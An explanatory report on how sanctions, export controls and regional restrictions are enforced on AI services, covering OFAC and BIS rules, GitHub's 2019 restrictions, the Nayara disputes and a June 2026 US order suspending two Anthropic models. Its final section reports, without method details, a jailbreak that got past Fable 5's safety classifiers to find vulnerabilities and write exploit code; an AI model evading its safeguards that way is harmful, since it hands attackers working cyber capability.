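# Enforcing sanctions and regional restrictions on AI: by the model's behavior or by infrastructure

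## What the rules forbid and where they can be enforced

A government may forbid its citizens and firms to deal with a country or a named person, require a licence before a technology goes abroad, or limit what an AI system may tell the public. AI companies add restrictions of their own for legal, commercial or security reasons. Most people use advanced AI models over the internet, on computers that the developer or a cloud company runs. The developer can therefore enforce a restriction in the model, by training or instructing it to refuse. It can also use the systems around the model to block requests and close accounts.

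Much of the relevant law is American, and two agencies administer most of it. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury, handles sanctions, which are legal bans on dealing with named persons, firms, governments or whole territories. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles export controls, which are legal limits on sending listed goods, software or technology to certain places, persons or uses. The two agencies apply different tests to the same act, and the difference matters a good deal for a service that runs on a distant server.

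### The kinds of rule

The broadest sanctions are embargoes on whole territories. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) gives Cuba and North Korea as examples. These embargoes cover services as well as goods, so they prohibit selling a chatbot subscription there unless an exemption or a licence applies. Many other sanctions programmes are named after a country but apply only to listed people and firms. A company that blocked all of those countries would turn away many people it may lawfully serve.

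Narrower sanctions work through lists. OFAC's main one, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, holds thousands of names from around the world, and US companies generally may not deal with anyone on it. The sanctions also cover many persons the list doesn't name. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company counts as blocked when blocked persons together own half or more of it, directly or through other companies. Suppose one blocked businessman owns 30 percent of a software firm and another owns 20 percent. The firm is blocked, even if OFAC has never listed it. If either man sells one percentage point to someone who isn't blocked, the rule no longer applies to the firm.

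Even OFAC's 50 percent rule has become less clear. The law firm Davis Polk describes enforcement actions between 2022 and 2025 in which OFAC treated a US trust as blocked because a blocked person could direct it, even though that person did not hold a 50 percent stake. The firm finds those actions, and OFAC's later guidance on sham transactions, in tension with the rule.

Export controls apply to particular goods and technology as well as to particular customers. They cover shipments of AI chips, and they also cover deemed exports, in which someone releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States and the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. A laboratory in California that shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa has legally exported them to India. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude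 Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that once a model itself is controlled, a company could make a deemed export without any foreign employee logging in to the model, because an internal tool or an autonomous agent passes the employee's request along. Nationality is also hard to verify at short notice. When a US order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two models made by the AI company Anthropic, the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign from domestic users, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

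AI companies also impose regional restrictions that no law requires. An unsupported region is a country or territory where a company does not offer its service, whether or not a law forbids it. Anthropic treats China as an unsupported region, and it also refuses service to firms elsewhere that are majority-owned by companies from unsupported regions.

Local content laws allow people to use a model but restrict its answers. China requires developers of public generative AI services to keep certain political content out of the services' output and to register their models with the internet regulator. China Briefing, a business publication, counts more than 700 registered models.

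Embargoes, barred names, ownership stakes and unsupported regions all concern who the user is, while content laws concern what the user asks for and receives. Export controls can involve both, since a licence can depend on the destination, the recipient and the intended use. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) treat destination, recipient and use as separate problems needing separate checks. For chips, they rate the best location checks as highly effective, stronger identity checks on buyers as moderately effective, and comparing the declared use with the buyer's line of business as weak. Those ratings are for data-centre hardware and do not apply directly to chatbot users, but their observation that an identity check before a sale cannot monitor the customer afterwards applies to both.

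### Strict liability and the pull towards blocking

Civil liability under US sanctions law is strict, so OFAC can penalise a company that neither knew nor had reason to know that it was dealing with a barred party. Criminal cases typically require a wilful or knowing violation, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), a legal guide. Under the main sanctions statute, the maximum civil penalty for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC put the fixed sum at $377,700 as of January 2025.

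If a customer pays $20 a month, turning them away costs the company $240 in a year's revenue. On these invented figures, and assuming the full $377,700 penalty, blocking is cheaper whenever the company puts the chance of a penalty above roughly 1 in 1,600. This calculation exaggerates the danger, because OFAC weighs the circumstances of each case, counts a good compliance programme in the company's favour, and may halve the base penalty for a company that reports itself. Even so, the company still has an incentive to block, because it risks a penalty if a barred user gets in, while most of the harm from a wrongful block falls on the lawful user.

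Large settlements give compliance departments more reason to treat a doubtful sign as a warning. In May, OFAC (2026) announced that Adani Enterprises, an Indian conglomerate, would pay $275 million to settle its potential civil liability over petroleum gas it had bought from a Dubai trader. The trader presented the gas as Omani and Iraqi, but OFAC concluded that red flags should have alerted Adani that it came from Iran. The case therefore does not show OFAC punishing a company that had no reason to suspect a violation.

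A lawful customer may be blocked because they share a name with someone on a sanctions list. OFAC suggests that the customer send the company a screenshot of the list search and a copy of an official identity document that shows the discrepancy. This helps only if the customer knows that a sanctions match caused the block.

### When using a model counts as exporting it

For most of the history of cloud computing, BIS did not treat the remote use of software in the United States as an export. It issued an opinion in January 2009 after a company asked whether cloud computing providers were exporters and whether they had to inquire about a customer's nationality. BIS reasoned that such a provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by the software trade group BSA, 2023). On that reasoning, the provider was not an exporter, and export law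 did not require it to ask about nationality. A second opinion extended this reasoning to the provider's own staff, so foreign administrators could maintain the systems without a deemed-export licence, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013).

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) dealt with complete applications. A foreign user who runs a program on an American server sends data and gets processed data back, while the program stays on the server. BIS found "no export of software" in this, even where the user was a foreign government agency and the program was a controlled type of encryption software.

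A hosted AI model fits the description closely. The user sends a prompt, the server returns text, and the model's parameters never leave the data centre. Under the 2014 opinion, however, an export of *technology* might still take place. A language model can write a technical manual, which an ordinary application rarely provides. So even on the older view, an answer full of controlled technical information could raise an export question that merely connecting to the model did not. This is an inference, because BIS was not writing about language models.

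The opinions also covered only BIS's rules. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of a user in Iran who receives no software from an American cloud provider but does receive a service, which OFAC's rules forbid. American AI companies therefore always had reason to block Iran under OFAC's rules, while BIS's rules gave them little reason to block remote users in most other countries.

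Congress has considered closing that gap. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would, if enacted, let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still described export rules for cloud access as a future possibility.

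China's draft export controls of October 2026 draw a line close to the one BIS drew in 2009, but expressly for AI. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports. They would ban the export of 14 and restrict 26. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, and the banned group includes AI that generates and mutates malicious code, as the commerce ministry explained in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) lists three conditions, any one of which would make a large model's core technology restricted: at least 10^26 floating-point operations of computation, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model, exceeds the parameter threshold. So does Kimi K3, but its developer has published the weights, and the draft excludes technology that is already public.

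The draft restricts deployment. According to 第一财经's *商务部：对于纳入限制类的人工智能技术开展海外本地化部署 属于技术出口管理范围* (2026), the ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, with automatic licensing for lower-risk arrangements such as a company's own overseas cloud. Serving foreigners through a website, an app or an API (the interface through which other software uses a model) does not count. The ministry also exempts light versions that run on a user's own device. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the test, because a light version still gives foreign users a copy of a model. The ministry seems to have considered risk as much as whether the technology leaves China.

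A rule of this kind is enforced through licences and contracts, so it does not depend on the model's behavior or require a check on foreign users at each request. This arrangement may not last. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese authorities had discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. Public consultation on the draft closed on November 15, and exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies until the final rules are issued.

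### One request, from user to answer

In a hypothetical case, an engineer working abroad asks an AI agent to repair a payroll program. Over an hour, the agent sends the model several hundred requests, each containing code and the results of earlier steps.

With API gating, the company blocks or limits a request before it reaches the model. Without reading the prompt, its servers can check the network address, which suggests a location, the account's billing details and any identity documents, and the model version requested. Gating therefore suits rules about territories and known customers but is of little use for rules about purpose. A network address locates a connection, which doesn't establish where the person is, and it doesn't reveal the engineer's citizenship or who owns the engineer's employer. If the agent is another company's product, the address and the account may both belong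 to that company, in which case the checks provide no direct information about the engineer.

A request that passes the gate reaches the model as text, including the system prompt (instructions and facts that come before the user's first message, usually out of the user's sight), the conversation so far and any files. The model itself can then decline, which is a model-level refusal. It has no access to the network address or payment record unless someone has written them into the text, but the content may show that the payroll belongs to a sanctioned shipping line or that the next task concerns centrifuge parts. This makes the model the natural place to enforce rules about what is requested, but it has only weak evidence of who is asking, because people lie and may mention Tehran for innocent reasons. When a model has open weights, meaning anyone can download and run its parameters, there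 are no company servers between it and the user, and trained-in refusal is the only one of these controls that comes with the model.

Account termination usually comes later, after the company has collected evidence over days or months. Staff and software can compare payments, link accounts that behave as one, and look up corporate records. An ownership rule more or less requires this work, since a single request does not show that a blocked person owns half of the customer's company. Meanwhile, the barred customer has had the service, and closing the account ends everything the customer was doing. A refusal would deny the engineer one answer, whereas termination forty minutes into the job could leave the payroll program half rewritten. Gating can do the same damage if the check runs on every request and the engineer's connection changes partway through.

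API gating and account termination together make up infrastructure enforcement, everything that the company does outside the model.

### Five measures

Comparing these layers requires assessing their accuracy, ease of evasion, and harm to lawful users, as well as counting blocked users. *Accuracy* covers false positives (lawful users wrongly blocked) and false negatives (barred users wrongly let through). *Ease of evasion* is how much money and effort a determined barred user needs to get in, and how often the attempt succeeds. An imperfect check can still be worth having; Avellar and Grunewald argue that, for chips, making evasion more costly is enough. *Harm to lawful users* depends on how many people are wrongly blocked and how badly it affects them. Losing work in progress is usually worse than failing to open an account.

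*Disclosure* is whether the user learns that a rule caused the block, which rule, and how to contest it. *Consistency of character* is whether the model shows the same values, honesty and manner to every user. Gating does not affect this consistency, since a person gets either the same model as everyone else or no model. A model that refuses requests based on where the user appears to live treats people differently, and training a model to satisfy one country's content law may also alter its answers in other countries.

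A check that seems accurate can still be wrong about most of the people it stops. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users and the rules bar 1 percent of them. A check that catches 90 percent of the barred users and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would stop 9,000 barred users and 9,900 permitted ones.

| | Check blocks | Check lets through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Barred users | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
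| Lawful users | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |

The check makes 9,000 correct blocks and 9,900 wrong ones, so a blocked user is slightly more likely to be lawful than barred. Overall it is right about 98.9 percent of users, which sounds impressive until one notices that a check that blocked nobody would be right about 99 percent. If *p* is the share of users whom the rules bar, *s* the share of those whom the check catches, and *f* the share of lawful users whom it wrongly flags, then the proportion of blocks that are correct is

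*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In this example, 47.6 percent of blocks are correct. That figure depends heavily on *p*, the share of users the rules bar, which a company seldom knows. If the rules bar only one user in a thousand, about 8 percent of the same check's blocks are correct. Lowering the false-positive rate, *f*, helps far more than catching a few extra barred users. At *p* = 1 percent, cutting *f* from 1 percent to 0.1 percent leaves 990 wrongful blocks and makes 90 percent of all blocks correct.

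A company could also run a second check on everyone whom the first one flags. If the second had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, only 99 lawful users would remain blocked, but the number of barred users who got through would rise from 1,000 to 1,900. Real checks are rarely independent. A traveller whose network address looks wrong may well have a foreign payment card too, and both checks would wrongly flag the same person. If the company suspends accounts while it runs the second check, all 9,900 lawful users flagged by the first lose access in the meantime, including any in the middle of a task.

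## GitHub and Microsoft: how sanctions cut-offs worked for ordinary software

Companies were cutting customers off from online software to comply with sanctions well before they had AI models to restrict. In 2019 GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code, restricted accounts that it linked to embargoed places. To do this, it had to work out where millions of people were, which was difficult. In 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner that the European Union had just put on its sanctions list. Microsoft knew who this customer was, and the dispute was over whether European law applied to an Indian company's email.

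### GitHub's restrictions

GitHub stores code in repositories, which can be public or private. In late July 2019, developers in Iran and Crimea could no longer open their private repositories. A notice on their dashboards, reproduced in CNX Software's *Github Has Restricted Accounts of Users from US Sanctioned Countries* (2019), cited US trade control law and invited anyone flagged in error to appeal. According to GeekWire, users in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria lost access to private repositories, paid organisation accounts and the marketplace for add-on tools. They could still use public repositories, but only for personal and non-commercial purposes.

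GitHub used several signals, including payment history and IP addresses, to determine where users were. Its trade-controls policy rules out using nationality or ethnicity. GitHub could also restrict an organisation's account and its owner's account if key people or members had "sufficient ties" to an embargoed place, so one member's location could affect colleagues elsewhere.

The restrictions came with almost no warning. IASGE's *U.S. Sanctions Impact on the Git Community*, a critical account by a research project on scholars' use of code-hosting sites, describes users waking up to find years of work locked, with no chance to back it up. One doctoral student publicly asked GitHub to return the code for a dissertation. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, replied to critics that "our understanding of the law does not give us the option" of advance notice. GitHub also believed it could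 not let restricted users download their private repositories.

IASGE asked which law forbade GitHub from warning users, since GitLab, another code host, had warned its own. When GitLab was preparing to move its service to Google's cloud, it told users in embargoed places that they might lose access and advised them to download their code first. This weakens GitHub's claim that the law forbade a warning but doesn't refute it, because GitLab was warning users about a future move, while GitHub was restricting accounts it had already identified as a legal problem.

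GitHub softened its position within days. It let individual users regain access to a private repository by making it public, which they could not reverse. GitHub treated public repositories as a form of personal communication, which it believed US law allowed. That may have been a sound reading of the rules, but it gave users, such as the author of an unpublished thesis, a strange choice between losing their work and losing its confidentiality.

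Friedman defended the policy as generous. GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019) contrasted the company's approach with that of firms that blocked embargoed countries entirely. It also acknowledged that lawmakers had designed sanctions for traditional goods and services, so digital companies faced "novel legal questions". GitHub had reason to be cautious, because a company can be liable for unknowingly serving a barred user. But legal uncertainty does not show that the law required every restriction GitHub chose.

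### Who was flagged wrongly

Some of the mistakes were easy to recognise. IASGE reports that GitHub restricted the account of a software engineer who said he lived and worked in Finland. In March 2020 GitHub disabled much of Aurelia, a widely shared toolkit for building web applications, citing US sanctions, although its lead developer lived in Seattle and worked for Microsoft. According to DevClass' *Microsoft sub GitHub cites US sanctions as it pulls repo access*, GitHub restored the project in under two hours, and Friedman apologised.

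Other users could appeal through the same form, but their appeals were not necessarily resolved as quickly. Friedman said that someone flagged in error could have the restrictions lifted "within hours", according to Techdirt's *What Happens When The US Government Tries To Take On The Open…*. The engineer in Finland had to submit photo identification and expected a longer wait.

GitHub's *2020 Transparency Report* (2021) lists 1,495 of these appeals in the second half of 2019 and 2,500 in 2020. The company approved 2,122 of the 2020 appeals, denied 316 and asked for more information in 62.

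| Region | Approved | Denied | More information requested |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Iran | 1,120 | 207 | 55 |
| Crimea | 804 | 77 | 4 |
| Syria | 105 | 18 | 1 |
| North Korea | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cuba | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown | 88 | 14 | 2 |

GitHub's 85 percent approval rate for appeals does not measure how often its flags were wrong. Some successful appellants had visited an embargoed place and returned home, so GitHub had located them correctly, but it did not separate those cases from its mistakes. It also did not publish the total number of restricted accounts, which is needed to calculate an error rate. People with good evidence were more likely to appeal than people who did live in an embargoed place, such as Tehran, though some wrongly blocked users probably gave up without appealing.

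The count shows that a person reviewing extra evidence often reached a different result from the first check. This is a good argument for having an appeal process, but a weaker one for taking away someone's files before the appeal.

### How an internet address becomes a location

An IP address doesn't include a country, so a service such as GitHub estimates a connection's location by looking up its address in a location database. The companies that sell these databases start with records from regional registries, which allocate blocks of addresses to internet providers and other organisations and record who holds each block. They combine those records with information from providers and network measurements.

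Delay is one useful measurement for locating a machine. Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a computer in Frankfurt sends a message and gets a reply after *t* milliseconds, the other machine can be at most about 100*t* kilometres away, because the signal travels both ways. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the machine is within 1,000 kilometres of Frankfurt, so it can't be in Tehran. A slow reply is much less informative, because a congested or indirect route can make a nearby machine seem distant. Researchers can narrow the area by measuring from several known places.

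Those measurements locate a machine, which may be far from the person using it. A virtual private network (VPN) passes a user's traffic through another server, so the website receives that server's address instead of the user's. Weinberg, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, used delay measurements to check the locations of 2,269 servers belonging to seven commercial services. About a third were definitely outside the countries that the operators advertised, and another third might have been. Location databases tended to agree with the advertised country. The study covered commercial relay servers, so its error rate is weak evidence about ordinary home connections. But it does show that databases can be least reliable for users who deliberately change their apparent location.

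GitHub's rules forbade users from hiding their location with VPNs or similar services, according to Neowin's *GitHub confirms heavy restrictions in U.S.-sanctioned regions like Iran and Syria*. Such a rule gives the company grounds to act if it discovers a hidden location, but does not help it detect one. Some lawful users also need a VPN for their employer's security, and their apparent location can change with the VPN server they use.

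Shared networks cause a different error. A mobile operator, university or company may send many people's traffic through one public address, and the database then assigns all of them the same location. Providers also move blocks of addresses between regions, and an outdated database can place a new customer in the previous customer's country.

A user's location doesn't show whether they live there or are visiting. GitHub's restrictions applied to people located or resident in embargoed places, so a visitor could trigger them. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *US trade sanctions force GitHub to restrict access*, the traveller then had to return to an unrestricted country and file an appeal. IASGE recounts that the workplace messaging company Slack deactivated accounts in a similar episode in December 2018, then apologised and said it would block access from embargoed places while leaving the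 accounts intact. Because the new block applied to the connection and not the account, users could sign in again once they had left, without waiting for someone to remove a flag.

Crimea is even harder to handle because US sanctions cover the peninsula but not the whole of Ukraine. A database that correctly returns "Ukraine" therefore doesn't show whether the sanctions apply. This problem may partly explain the high number of successful Crimean appeals, though many could also have come from people who had moved away.

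Even a small error rate would affect many GitHub users. Tech Monitor put the site's user base at about 31 million developers. If location checks wrongly placed one in 10,000 of them in an embargoed region, about 3,100 people would lose access. This rate is hypothetical, but no plausible improvement in the location databases would remove the need for an appeals process.

### What the Treasury expects of location data

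American regulators accept that location checks are imperfect, but they have penalised companies that collected location data and did not use it. In December 2020, OFAC announced that BitGo, a cryptocurrency wallet provider, would pay $98,830 to settle 183 apparent violations. Users who appeared to be in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria had signed in to its service. BitGo recorded their IP addresses for security purposes but did not use them to identify users in sanctioned places.

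The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken checked customers' locations when they opened an account but not when they made later transactions, and some of those transactions came from IP addresses that appeared to be in Iran. In November 2022 Kraken agreed to pay $362,158.70 over 826 apparent violations and to invest another $100,000 in sanctions controls.

The payments work out at roughly $540 per apparent violation for BitGo and $440 for Kraken, a tiny fraction of the statutory maximum. BitGo had more reason to worry that its payment far exceeded the value of the transactions, which totaled only about $9,100. A compliance department would reasonably conclude that it should check every address it records, and keep checking after sign-up.

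Repeated checks close the gap that Kraken left open, but they can cut off a lawful traveller partway through a task. The settlements did not require either company to delete customers' data or deny them an explanation. A firm can screen every connection and still give people a clear notice and a quick appeal.

### What the restrictions achieved, and the licence for Iran

Many Iranian developers kept using GitHub during the restrictions. *The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2024) followed 5,743 users who gave their location as Iran and had registered before the restrictions. Of these, 34 percent stopped contributing while the restrictions were in force, and about 96 percent of those who stopped returned afterwards. Another 3,748 contributed both during and after the restrictions.

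The study describes the continuing contributors as having found a way around the sanctions. Its data don't establish this, because GitHub had left public repositories open and Iranians could contribute to them without evading anything. The return rate has a worse problem, because the study excluded every user with no contributions in 2022. Anyone who abandoned GitHub for good in 2019 would therefore be missing from the sample. The finding that a third of even these persistent users stopped contributing is more informative, and the share was probably higher for the whole population.

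Activity also rose in 2020 in all eight places the study covered, including Greece and Kenya, which faced no such restrictions. The pandemic and GitHub's general growth make it hard to isolate the effect of sanctions on total activity.

On January 5, 2021, GitHub announced in *Advancing developer freedom* that it had obtained a US government licence to offer all its services, free and paid, to individuals and organisations in Iran. GitHub had persuaded OFAC that developers' work served American foreign policy. According to MSPoweruser, Friedman said the effort took two years. Iranian users had been without full service for about seventeen months.

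Human rights advocates welcomed the licence for their own reasons. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021) argues that restrictions on foreign services push Iranians towards domestic ones, which the state can monitor and censor. On that view, a cut-off meant to pressure the government can make its surveillance easier.

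Even under the licence, people on sanctions lists and certain officials remained barred, and payment companies could still reject Iranian cards. GitHub's policy also still lists Iran among the places where it may not sell Copilot, its AI coding assistant, without authorisation, so a developer in Tehran may be able to keep private code on the site but not buy Copilot. Developers in Syria had to wait until more than four years after the Iran licence, when the United States relaxed its Syrian sanctions and export controls. GitHub then announced that it would restore private and paid services there, including Copilot.

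### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Nayara runs India's third-largest refinery, at Vadinar in Gujarat, and about 6,600 filling stations. The Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of it. The EU sanctioned Nayara by name on July 18, 2025, so Microsoft did not need to infer from an address or a chain of shareholders that the company was sanctioned.

Microsoft cut Nayara off on July 22, according to Reuters' sources, cited in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Employees lost access to official email and company data needed for daily operations, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian internet company, so that staff could at least write to one another. The refinery was also cutting production at the time because of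 shipping and storage problems. There is no good evidence that the loss of email slowed the refinery.

Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft was withholding Nayara's own data and tools, which Nayara had fully paid for (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). Its lawyers argued that neither Indian law nor the contract justified the suspension (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). In a public statement, Nayara attributed the decision to Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the EU sanctions.

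In *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd* (2025), the Delhi High Court moved quickly but decided very little. Its first order summoned Microsoft to appear on July 30 but did not direct it to restore service. Service was back by the hearing, and the court closed the case that day, leaving both sides' legal arguments open. A week later, another order allowed Nayara to send Microsoft its remaining grievances and required Microsoft to address them.

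The court's orders do not support Nayara's claim, reported in WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025), that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour. The lawsuit may well have sped up the restoration, but Microsoft restored the services before any judge ordered it to. In Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025), Microsoft mentioned its commitment to customers and its talks with the EU on "service continuity". It did not explain why European law had required the suspension on July 22 but permitted the service eight days later.

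### SAP's longer dispute over the same sanctions

When Nayara sued SAP India, part of the German business-software group SAP, the two sides argued in full the legal question that Microsoft had avoided. On July 24, 2025, SAP India told Nayara that its licence had become inactive because of an "export issue", and then that EU sanctions prevented further support. Nayara lost access to software patches, licence keys and technical experts, which it said it needed to adapt its systems to a new Indian tax regime.

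Nayara argued that the EU regulation did not cover its contract with SAP India, which was between two Indian companies, under Indian law, for services in India. The regulation applies to people and companies of the member states and to business done at least partly in the EU. SAP replied that the support depended on SAP India's German parent. It also pointed to a newer provision requiring European companies to make their "best efforts" to stop foreign subsidiaries from undermining sanctions. The contract allowed SAP to suspend support where export law required it, and SAP said that continuing could expose it to criminal penalties in Germany.

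In September 2025, Justice Amit Bansal declined to order SAP to restore its services to Nayara Energy immediately, before SAP had filed its reply (*Nayara Energy Limited vs Sap India Private Limited & Anr*, 2025). On September 21, 2026, the same court directed SAP India to restore the services at once (Jha, *EU sanctions cannot override contracts*). Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026) describes the finding of a breach of contract as *prima facie*, meaning based on a first assessment of the case, and Business Today's *Nayara Energy gets interim court relief* (2026) describes the order as interim. In November, the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported an order that the support continue.

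If SAP's reading of European law is correct, obeying the Indian court may mean breaking the law in Germany. A more accurate customer check would not resolve the conflict, because neither side disputes who Nayara is.

The speed of remedies varied widely in these cases. A prominent American developer got a mistaken block lifted in under two hours. Nayara, a large refiner, had its email back in eight days but waited nearly fourteen months for an order against SAP. Iranian developers waited even longer for a licence that only GitHub could realistically pursue. Someone locked out of their dissertation could file an appeal form, but this didn't help if GitHub had identified their location correctly.

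A code repository or mail server can only accept or reject a request. It cannot assess whether an exception applies, answer a question about the rule or bring a task to a safe stopping point, so GitHub's staff had to write the notice, handle the appeals and decide whether a user could recover any files. When the cut-off left no time for backups, users' work stayed on a server they could no longer use.

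## The US order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to know which of its users were foreign nationals, which is even harder to observe than the user locations GitHub had to work out. On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. By late Friday evening Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer.

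### From the first call to the return of access

The order followed a warning from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source says the company was told in a call at 1 pm Eastern to take down both models within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports instead that the 90 minutes came after the letter. By either account, Fable 5 seems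 to have stayed online for hours after the deadline.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. Anthropic needed one before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that such a letter binds the company immediately, without public consultation. The letter also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Formally, the letter imposed a licence requirement and not a ban, but it had the same effect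 as a ban because Anthropic had no licence that Friday evening.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the legal definition of a foreign national excludes US citizens and lawful permanent residents but includes companies incorporated abroad. An Indian engineer in California could therefore use Fable 5 with a green card but not with a work visa.

The letter cited two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The other covers the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers that risk plausible, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but knows of no precedent for using this power to require a licence for every foreign person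 worldwide.

Two weeks later, on June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relaxed the order in a letter. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The letter did not mention Fable 5, the public version, which stayed offline. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, for US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. This makes sense if the government was relying more on knowing the recipients than on the model's ability to refuse.

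The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The outage lasted a little over eighteen days. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect those services. Anthropic had offered paying subscribers Fable 5 at no extra cost through June 22, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026), but the shutdown took away the last ten days, which were most of the promotion. For a week after the model returned, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly usage limits on it. After that, they had to use credits.

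### Why Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality

Anthropic said it suspended everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An online service usually holds an email address, payment details and a record of network addresses, none of which establishes citizenship. Blocking users by location would have cut off Americans abroad while still admitting foreign students and visa workers in the United States, and serving any of them could have violated the order. A passport check would have wrongly excluded green-card holders, whom the order allowed to use the models even though they carry foreign passports. Anthropic would have needed immigration documents as well, for a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

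Business customers were even harder, because Anthropic may see only one corporate account with hundreds of employees behind it. Greenberg Traurig points out that some companies' sales platforms and coding tools adopt the newest model automatically, so employees might not have known they were using Fable 5.

Anthropic could have tried to keep serving American businesses that employed no foreign nationals, but few would have qualified. If 5 percent of workers at US companies were foreign nationals under the order, spread evenly, a company with 50 employees would have about an 8 percent chance of employing none (0.95^50 ≈ 0.077). With 200 employees, the chance falls to about 1 in 29,000. The 5 percent is invented and real hiring is uneven, but almost any large customer would have employed at least one foreign national.

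Business customers were better placed to apply the rule, since employers generally know which of their staff are working on visas. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out which users, business units and countries had access to the models. With a few weeks' notice, a company could have restricted a tool to permitted staff and certified this to Anthropic, but it could hardly have done so on a Friday evening. Time was therefore the main obstacle for businesses. For individual subscribers, Anthropic would have needed to check identities on a scale it was not prepared for.

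Reddie remarks that shutting down access may also have served a political purpose, since a worldwide outage put pressure on the government. That is possible, but Anthropic had sufficient reason to shut down access without a political motive, because it faced criminal penalties for serving prohibited users and could not identify them.

The June 26 letter avoided the problem by requiring Anthropic to check only whether an organisation was on the list. An organisation's listing also covered its foreign employees. The exemption for Anthropic's own foreign staff fixed another problem with the order, which Rozenshtein had warned might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

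### The disputed jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Fable 5 relied partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. As a safety margin, Anthropic had set them to block many harmless cybersecurity requests too. Amazon's researchers nevertheless got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

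Lutnick's letter said that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might deploy the models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, defended the order as a last resort. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks argued that the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A White House official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) said that "our hands were tied". A press report also said that officials suspected Chinese access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this with the company, according to Fortune (2026).

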